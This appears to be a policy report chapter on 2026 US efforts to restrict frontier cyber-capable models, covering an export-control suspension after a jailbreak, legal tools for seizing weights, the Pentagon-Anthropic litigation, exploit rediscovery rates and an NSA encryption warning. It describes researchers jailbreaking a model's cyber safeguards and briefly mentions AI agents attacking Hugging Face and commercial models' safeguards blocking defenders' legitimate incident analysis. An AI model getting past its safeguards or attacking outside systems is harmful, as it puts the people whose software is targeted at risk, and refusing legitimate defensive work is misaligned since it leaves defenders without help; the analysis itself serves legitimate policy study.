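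Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, since no developer knows how to make a model jailbreak-proof. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could launch anything. It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe launches, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

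Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the security experts' letter against the restrictions. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find individual flaws and write short programs to demonstrate them. They had not got it to search a huge body of code for hours and then build complete exploit chains, which he considers the real strength of Mythos. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would do what Amazon had asked without refusing, so he thought the researchers had bypassed a protection that other models didn't have. He thought the government should restrict only the ability to produce full working exploits.

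Stamos works for an AI security company and wants defenders to have these models, but Katie Moussouris, the security strategist who has also criticised the equities process, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. But Anthropic gave her the report, and nobody outside government has seen the evidence on the other side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The department has not published that evaluation.

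The public evidence better supports Anthropic and Stamos's view of the jailbreak. Officials allowed Fable back within three weeks without explaining what had changed. Stamos believed Anthropic had made small changes to its filter. If so, the flaw doesn't sound serious enough to have put a cyber weapon in public hands. But officials may have been worried about the Mythos models in general and acted when the jailbreak added to that worry.

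Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. The Pentagon had been trying to cut Anthropic off since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

### The NSA's part

The evidence of the NSA's involvement comes from a Washington Post report, which Herrera and Nolan summarise. According to the Post, the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, and so before Amazon's researchers had found anything. The dispute at that point was about the customers for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get the model, and the administration approved them. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company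 that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

The Post relied on anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper, and that the Post's report makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. Still, the claim fits what one would expect an intelligence agency to want. If it is true, the NSA asked for gatekeeping because a model with exceptional hacking ability might reach China, which is close to what the forecasters predicted.

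The NSA did not issue the order, and no public evidence shows that it chose the timing or the terms. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need formal approval from the Defense Department. He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre. The order also cost parts of the NSA their access to Mythos 5, which the agency would probably have avoided if it had been in charge of the order.

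### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, employs a Canadian engineer in Chicago and shows her the design of a controlled radar. The law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export", although nothing has left Illinois. The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

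Commerce applied the same idea to a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer. A company with hundreds of millions of users may know their email addresses and card numbers, but it rarely knows their nationality. National Law Review (2026) explains that if a bank's software sends requests to Fable for its staff, the bank also has to find out which employees are foreign. Anthropic could not do any of this in an evening, so it blocked access for everyone.

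The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. None had been nearly as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an argument that the order probably covered foreigners as a side effect of the only legal tool available. The order of events on 12 June supports this, since officials first demanded that Anthropic take both models down entirely and turned to export law when it did not.

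### Is using a model an export?

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible when he wrote about it three days later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect a developer's foreign researchers, including some of those it needed to fix the jailbreak.
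- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This could justify blocking such answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if the developer's filters did not work, which was the very point in dispute.
- **Access to the running model.** Commerce has traditionally treated the remote use of software as a service rather than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

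More broadly, he criticizes the government for using a letter without standards to settle a disputed technical question about a company it was already fighting. He argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should first specify when and how it can do so.

Other lawyers were harsher about the claim that access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which advised that using software in the cloud is not an export and were still on the department's website. The government's best answer is that distillation brings access closer to handing over the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning,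 it argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers an export. The essay also finds it odd that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few hostile countries to exclude the citizens of every ally.

No judge decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had its own reasons to settle quickly. Kessler has since told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The threat can work even if the legal theory is wrong, since a developer may lose weeks of sales before a court rules.

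### The other legal tools

An export order can block users' access to a model, but it can't give an agency the weights. The US government has several other legal tools, most of them much older than AI.

| Tool | What it permits | Highest level it could reach | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept government orders and fill them first | Exclusive use for a time, if the government claims all the capacity | It may not force a company to make a product that it doesn't sell |
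| Invention Secrecy Act | Ordering an inventor to keep a patent application secret | Gatekeeping over publication | A developer need not apply for a patent |
| Classification | Restricting who may see government information | Exclusive use of a version made for the government | It does not cover a company's own information |
| Arms-export rules | Requiring a licence to export listed military items | Gatekeeping | Officials would have to treat a general business product as a military item |
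| Contract terms | Whatever both sides agree | Any level, including custody | The developer can refuse |
| Purchase or seizure | Acquiring a company's property for public use | Custody | Seizure needs authority from Congress and fair payment |

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Pentagon could order Larkfield to serve it before other customers. Its case for demanding a Heron without refusals would be weaker. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Larkfield could argue that a retrained Heron is a new product, and that its usage policy is one of its terms. No court has settled either point. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The officials in *AI 2027* who plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors would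 have to read broadly the act's remaining power to "allocate" materials, services and facilities.

In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to have secrecy orders placed on two civilian encryption devices, one of them designed by a university professor, and backed down in both cases after protests. The act works only because inventors must describe their inventions to the government to get patents. AI developers protect weights by keeping them secret, so officials would have no patent application to act on.

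Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify a model, like any other information, only if the government owns it, controls it or has had it produced. If Larkfield trained a special Heron on intercepted messages under an NSA contract, the agency could probably classify that version, but the order would not cover the commercial Heron. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even if a private citizen works it out alone. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and a government that wanted Aschenbrenner's project would probably need one.

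The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter than the Commerce rules that Lutnick used. Congress has barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to put an item on its list of controlled items, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. The list covered commercial encryption until 1996, so there is a precedent for including software. But the department's policy reserves the list for items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage, and a model that writes both marketing copy and exploits fits that description poorly. The rules also count disclosure to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a listing could lead to another general shutdown.

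That leaves buying the weights or taking them. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that this can include trade secrets. The president can't do it alone, however. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority from Congress to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A separate statute lets agencies use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and pay the owner later, but it does not cover trade secrets.

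Setting a price would also be difficult. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan. A copy of one model's weights should cost far less than the whole company, but no sale of a leading American model's weights has established a market price, and the developer could claim that a leak from the government's copy would destroy its business. A government therefore cannot get custody with the existing tools unless the developer agrees or a new law is passed.

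### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court then withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court agreed in a similar case in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what code does when someone runs it.

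Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because people don't write them line by line to explain an idea and can't read them as an argument. A researcher who publishes open weights for others to study could still argue, much as Bernstein did, that a licensing rule restrains publication. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best weights secret, so they would struggle to argue that the government has stopped them from publishing those weights.

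A model's answers look more like speech, since people read them and have some right to receive information. A court would probably give the government more freedom to restrict a working exploit, even though it is also text, because of what it does. A rule aimed only at exploits would be easier to defend than the June order, which barred foreigners from using Fable even for harmless tasks such as translation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had treated published code as speech.

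Congress has also written some protection for speech into ordinary statutes. The president's power to impose economic sanctions does not cover "informational materials", and Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers fall into that category. The export rules also have an exception for published software. Both exceptions favour open-weight models.

National security sometimes overrides these protections. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

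### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The First Amendment case that Anthropic won in 2026 concerned its criticism of the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the policy governing the Pentagon's use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not give up those two limits.

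On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This is the closest American officials are publicly known to have come to using the law to take decisions away from a developer. Compelling supply would have let the Pentagon use Claude on its own terms but given it no claim to the weights. Anthropic had already agreed to let Claude be used for hacking, so that was not the cause of the dispute.

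Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a statute meant to address sabotage by adversaries. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him because it implied that Claude was essential to national security, and the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating afterwards also counted against him. Lin did not question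 the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

Her ruling also establishes that Anthropic can't access Claude once it is on a national security system. The Pentagon had argued that the company might tamper with the model there, but later abandoned the claim. Anthropic also can't see how the department uses Claude on those systems, and can enforce its usage policy only through its contract. The Pentagon therefore already had practical control of the copy it was running, and wanted to be free of the usage terms it had agreed to.

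In the Washington case, however, the government won. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the company's intentions are good.

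Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but that the decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

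The Washington ruling gives the Pentagon strong leverage over any developer that wants its business. Every leading company trains its models to refuse some requests, and the department can now exclude a company for such refusals. A company might weaken its safeguards to avoid that. If it won't, the Pentagon can punish it only by giving up its model, which is awkward when the NSA has kept using that company's product.

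## Would holding a model like a cyber weapon work?

If Congress passed a law letting an agency take a model's weights, how much the agency gained would depend on how closely the model resembles the cyber weapons the agency already holds, which keep their value because few people know about them. An exploit is a closer comparison for Mythos than the atomic bomb, which Krishnan uses mainly to make the point that the model's makers may be unable to control it. He concedes that no zero-day has killed people on that scale.

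| | Exploit | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Getting into systems that run a particular product | Writing, programming and research, as well as finding and exploiting flaws |
| Number of users | A small team with clearances | Up to hundreds of millions of people |
| Loss of value with use | High, because each use may reveal it and a patch ends it | Low, though newer models may overtake it within months |
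| Need for secrecy | High, because the product's maker can patch the flaw once it knows | High for the weights, low for the model's existence and most of its answers |
| Cost to build | From thousands of dollars of model use to millions on the broker market | Scarce chips, large data centres and a research staff |
| Who needs it for defence | Almost nobody, since a description of the flaw is usually enough | Software makers, banks, hospitals and the agencies themselves |

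The most important difference between an exploit and a model is how defenders can use them. The company that makes the mail program needs a description of the flaw to patch it, and has little use for the exploit afterward. The model remains useful because the company's engineers will keep writing code, and some of it will have flaws. An agency that keeps a model to itself therefore deprives defenders of a way to find many later flaws, while keeping an exploit secret prevents one repair.

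A leaked model would also have different consequences from a leaked exploit. Microsoft could patch the flaw behind EternalBlue, but no patch can stop a thief from continuing to use a stolen model against new software.

How long an exploit stays secret depends partly on who else has a model that could find the same flaw.

### How long does a flaw stay secret?

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds a flaw that its first discoverer already knows about. The RAND study of one seller's exploits estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other open-source software. They estimated that a second person or group independently finds 15 to 20% of flaws within a year.

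RAND counted only public discoveries, so its figure would not include a flaw that a rival intelligence service found and kept. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products that many researchers search, and flaws that someone has reported are probably easier to find than those a professional seller collects. The rediscovery rate for an agency's own flaws could therefore fall between the two estimates or outside them.

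If others find a share *r* of the stock each year, (1 − *r*)^*t* of it is still secret after *t* years. Half is still secret when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*).

| Yearly rate | Basis | Half-life of the stock | Still secret after five years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 11.8 years | 75 |
| 15% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, low estimate | 4.3 years | 44 |
| 20% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, high estimate | 3.1 years | 33 |
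| 50% | An assumption, if many parties run capable models | 1 year | 3 |

The 50% rate was not measured, but there is some reason to expect it to rise. Anthropic's researchers had to give each copy of Mythos a different file because the copies would otherwise have found the same flaws. Weaker models can also find some of the flaws that Mythos finds. According to the policy group Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos used the ordinary models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a good harness to reproduce findings by Mythos. The start-up Aisle claims similar results with open models. Reproducing a known finding is easier than searching without knowing whether a flaw exists, so these demonstrations probably overstate how often an independent search would succeed.

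If others rediscovered 5.7% of flaws each year, an official who judged that nobody else would find the mail-server flaw would usually be right for years. If they rediscovered 50%, they would know half of the flaws she had kept by the time of the American equities board's yearly review. NOBUS judgements that rest on rivals' lack of skill would no longer hold, and the board would need to review such flaws far more often. The change would not affect judgements that rest on physical access, such as a tap on a certain undersea cable.

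The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but others find the easy ones first, so the rest should last longer than the half-life implies. Losses may also come in bursts, because many people will search the same programs as soon as a better model appears. Flaws can also disappear without being rediscovered, for example when a software maker rewrites the code. That may help explain why the exploits in the RAND study lasted about seven years on average, rather than the 17 years that a steady loss of 5.7% a year would give.

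The calculation also leaves out what happens after a flaw becomes public. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the median time to fix one of these completely has risen from 32 to 43 days. An exploit can still work during that time. The calculation also ignores how quickly an agency can find new exploits. An agency that can use a good model to replace a lost exploit in a few nights gives up less when it discloses a flaw, so the model weakens the case for hoarding, although it also makes hoarding easier.

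### How long would a model stay exclusive?

A model's lead over its rivals is much shorter than the life of most exploits. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, judged that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

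In mid-July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests but significantly worse than the most recent frontier models. The tests don't show how many months behind Kimi K3 was, but they confirm that a gap remained. A researcher has since used Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities in real software, according to Aspen Digital.

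Officials and analysts expected the gap to close soon. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies called for swift action in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to CyberScoop, they expected the hacking ability of restricted models to become broadly available within the year despite the companies' efforts to withhold it, but cited no classified evidence. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that most assessments say China already has such models or is slightly less than a year away from having them. In April Anthropic estimated six to 18 months, which Krishnan considers optimistic.

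If the lag reported by the British institute also held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. An agency that had taken Astra for its exclusive use would then need to take Astra's successor as well.

However, exclusive use might lengthen the lag. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an "industrial scale". Distilling a model requires access to its answers, so a model that only an agency could query would be harder to copy. It is unknown how much time this would gain, because nobody has published an estimate of how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation.

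### The case for custody

The danger of theft is the best reason for an agency to hold the weights. Krishnan notes that Anthropic accidentally exposed Mythos in a publicly accessible data cache before it was ready to announce the model, though he does not claim the weights were there. Philip Reiner, head of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies must secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

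But Reiner was asking the companies to do this. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the think tank IAPS, likewise recommends that the government learn more about how companies protect their advanced internal models. The government could use that information to demand better security without taking the model. If an agency took a copy while the developer kept its own, spies would have a second place to steal from. To avoid that, the agency would have to make the company delete its weights, which would leave the company without its product.

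Custody could also give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, Project Glasswing had found about 23,000 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which 1,587 were confirmed as serious. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 of the serious ones, and 75 of those had been patched. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, but the figures make it look less effective, which is some reason to believe them.

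Those numbers support delaying general release but not agency custody, because Anthropic itself created the delay by limiting access while it kept the weights. Taking over the model would not add anyone to write or check patches. If the agency also shut out the Glasswing partners, it would interrupt those companies' search for flaws in their own software.

The third argument concerns who answers for an attack. Krishnan writes that the NSA's leaked tools at least came from programmes with "nominal accountability structures", while Mythos came from a company's product plans. An NSA operator needs legal authority for a break-in and has superiors who can stop it, unlike a criminal with a stolen access code. But the operator must follow the same rules whether the agency owns the model or rents it, so custody adds little to her accountability.

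Holding a model like a cyber weapon might reduce accountability for the model itself. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have been much less comfortable with an intelligence agency in that role, and the agency might have classified its findings.

### The case against custody

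When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines. If an agency closed the leading American models to outsiders, more defenders would probably turn to Chinese ones.

An agency could search the country's software itself and pass on what it found, but it would need the private source code of thousands of companies, which would have to trust an organisation that also breaks into computers. Some might agree if the alternative was no search at all. But Krishnan estimates that private owners hold about 85% of American critical infrastructure, so the job would be enormous, and many of those owners could search their own software if they had access to the model.

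Custody also wouldn't make an agency independent of the developer. The NSA reportedly needed Anthropic's engineers to adapt Mythos, and the classified data centres didn't have enough chips for some of the newest models. The government is working on the chip shortage. The president's science adviser co-leads a "compute roadmap" for the national security agencies, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. More chips would let an agency run the model it had taken, but building a better one would require researchers like those the companies employ.

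Leicht's deeper worry is that government control could sustain itself. A government that controlled the best AI could use it to monitor competing developers, track advanced chips and widen its own lead. Technologies normally spread because others find them useful, but a state with that much control over chips and software might stop AI from spreading.

A supporter of custody can answer that private companies concentrate power too, and that voters cannot remove their executives. This is a good reason for public oversight, which Congress could provide without transferring the weights. Two bills introduced on 23 July would do this. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order either step for a model that can cause catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce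 Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic risk.

Finally, agencies and their contractors have lost exploits before, but a model's weights are much harder to steal, so that record does not prove they would lose a model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.4 terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, but a security team is more likely to notice a transfer of that size than the theft of a few small files. The thief would also need expensive machines to run the model. Still, Schulte and Williams were trusted insiders, and an agency would have to give some insiders access to the weights too.

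On this evidence, custody would give an agency a stronger guarantee that it could keep using a particular model, and might better protect that model from theft. But it would be a poor way to keep the capability from rivals for more than a few months, and much of the harm would fall on defenders.

### Trusted access and a clearinghouse

Trusted access is meant to achieve the same delay with less harm to defenders. Hugging Face might have been able to use an American model to investigate the attack if a developer had vetted the company beforehand.

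The first programmes mostly served organisations that were already good at security. Krishnan noted in April that no one had announced a way for a town's water authority to get the kind of scanning that Microsoft and Cisco could do with Mythos. He wanted Anthropic to reserve part of its $100 million in usage credits for such operators. The June executive order directed CISA to help some of them, and Aspen Digital suggests that the agency publish a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with the harnesses to run them.

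Access alone won't do much for a water authority with no security team. Someone has to separate real flaws from false alarms, so Aspen Digital wants CISA to supply worked examples, advice on checking results, and training along with the tools. CSIS adds that AI-based defence has so far had its best results in controlled or pilot settings. A small utility could take years to get the same benefit, and attackers may have comparable models well before then.

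A clearinghouse deals with the next stage, when more reports arrive than the few people receiving them can handle. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse reportedly uses VINCE, a platform for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, designed by Carnegie Mellon University and sponsored by CISA. Aspen Digital welcomes the project but finds little public detail on how it will check patches or prioritize flaws. Several private efforts, including Patch the Planet and Alpha Omega, already scan and repair open-source software. Most do not include the government or give the maintainers who must write the patches a role in running the efforts.

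CISA has directed civilian federal agencies to prioritize flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The mail-server flaw would rank high on most of these criteria because the server accepts messages from anyone and a successful attacker can run commands on it. A flaw that could only crash an isolated office printer could be fixed later.

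A clearinghouse could also supply the missing rediscovery rate. Because Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports, its staff will see how often two companies' models find the same flaw, and how many weeks apart. If they shared those figures with the equities board, the board could replace the 2017 estimates with current ones. But Gold Eagle's collection of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to a thief, or to any agency allowed to use it for operations, so its managers need to delete the details once they are no longer needed for repairs.

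Some software will stay vulnerable whatever defenders do. Krishnan's examples are a pacemaker, which doctors cannot update like a phone, and the control system of a nuclear plant, whose operators cannot halt the reactor for every patch. He recommends backup systems and manual controls for these cases.

CSIS also wants the government to learn more about the models. It supports the 30-day review in the June order and proposes a new federally funded research centre that could analyse training data, algorithms and weights. The centre might need a copy of the weights or supervised access to them on the developer's machines. If its mandate were limited to research, the government would be able to evaluate a model much better without deciding how the company used it.

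### The encryption warning of December 2026

The NSA's encryption warning of 2 December came after months of AI discoveries in cryptography. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude could find mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms themselves. Claude's earlier discoveries in cryptography had been mistakes programmers made when using the algorithms.

One of the July attacks was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that NIST was reviewing. Claude took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of paid model use to develop and verify the attack, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People mainly managed the project and checked computations. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Publication worked well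 here because HAWK was still a candidate and its designers could drop it.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards central to the government's defence against future quantum computers. The company found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

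Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to those same standards. Its warning concerned a different discovery, which AI companies had disclosed privately to the government, according to a US official in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official declined to name the companies. If the private finding weakens older encryption, moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA still makes sense. The NSA also stressed that owners should be able to replace any algorithm quickly, which would help if the new standards turned out to be weak.

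The advisory asked operators to list where they use public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and to update the software that sets up secure connections. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order in 2026 had already moved the deadline for the federal government to complete its transition from 2035 to 2030.

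Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "something" separate from Anthropic's paper and could not give all the details. He advised people to treat RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two widely used older methods, as affected. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. The move suggests Prince took the briefing seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone can break either method. The cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi calls the claim that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken a hypothesis, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*.

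The government and the companies told the public to change its encryption but withheld the method of attack. Fixing a weakness without revealing it is easier with an algorithm than with the mail program. When the mail company releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong, but replacing RSA with ML-KEM reveals nothing new about how to attack RSA. Rivals can still infer from the warning that there may be something to find, and they can set their own models to look for it.

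The NSA may have given up less than it seems, because new encryption protects only future messages. Intelligence services store encrypted messages they cannot yet read, in the hope of decrypting them later. If the private discovery leads to a working attack, the NSA could use it on foreign traffic it has already collected. Rival services could do the same with any American traffic they have stored.

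A later report suggests that the NSA wanted more secrecy than its public warning implied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. Faisal notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. If the report is right, the NSA went beyond seeking influence over who gets a finished model and also sought influence over which discoveries the companies made. But this was a request, and the companies still had the models and the researchers.

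Academic cryptographers want a more open arrangement. In November, 21 researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose such findings. One member, Chris Peikert, had just asked AI companies to give academics access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Reports of failed attacks would help users judge which algorithms had withstood a serious search for weaknesses. A small team working under NSA supervision could also supply that information, but only if the agency let it publish.

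The agencies have not disclosed which systems the private finding affects, how much computing power an attack would take, or whether the NSA may use the finding against foreign targets. They also have not said whether any of this went through the equities process, in which other departments could have argued for fuller disclosure.
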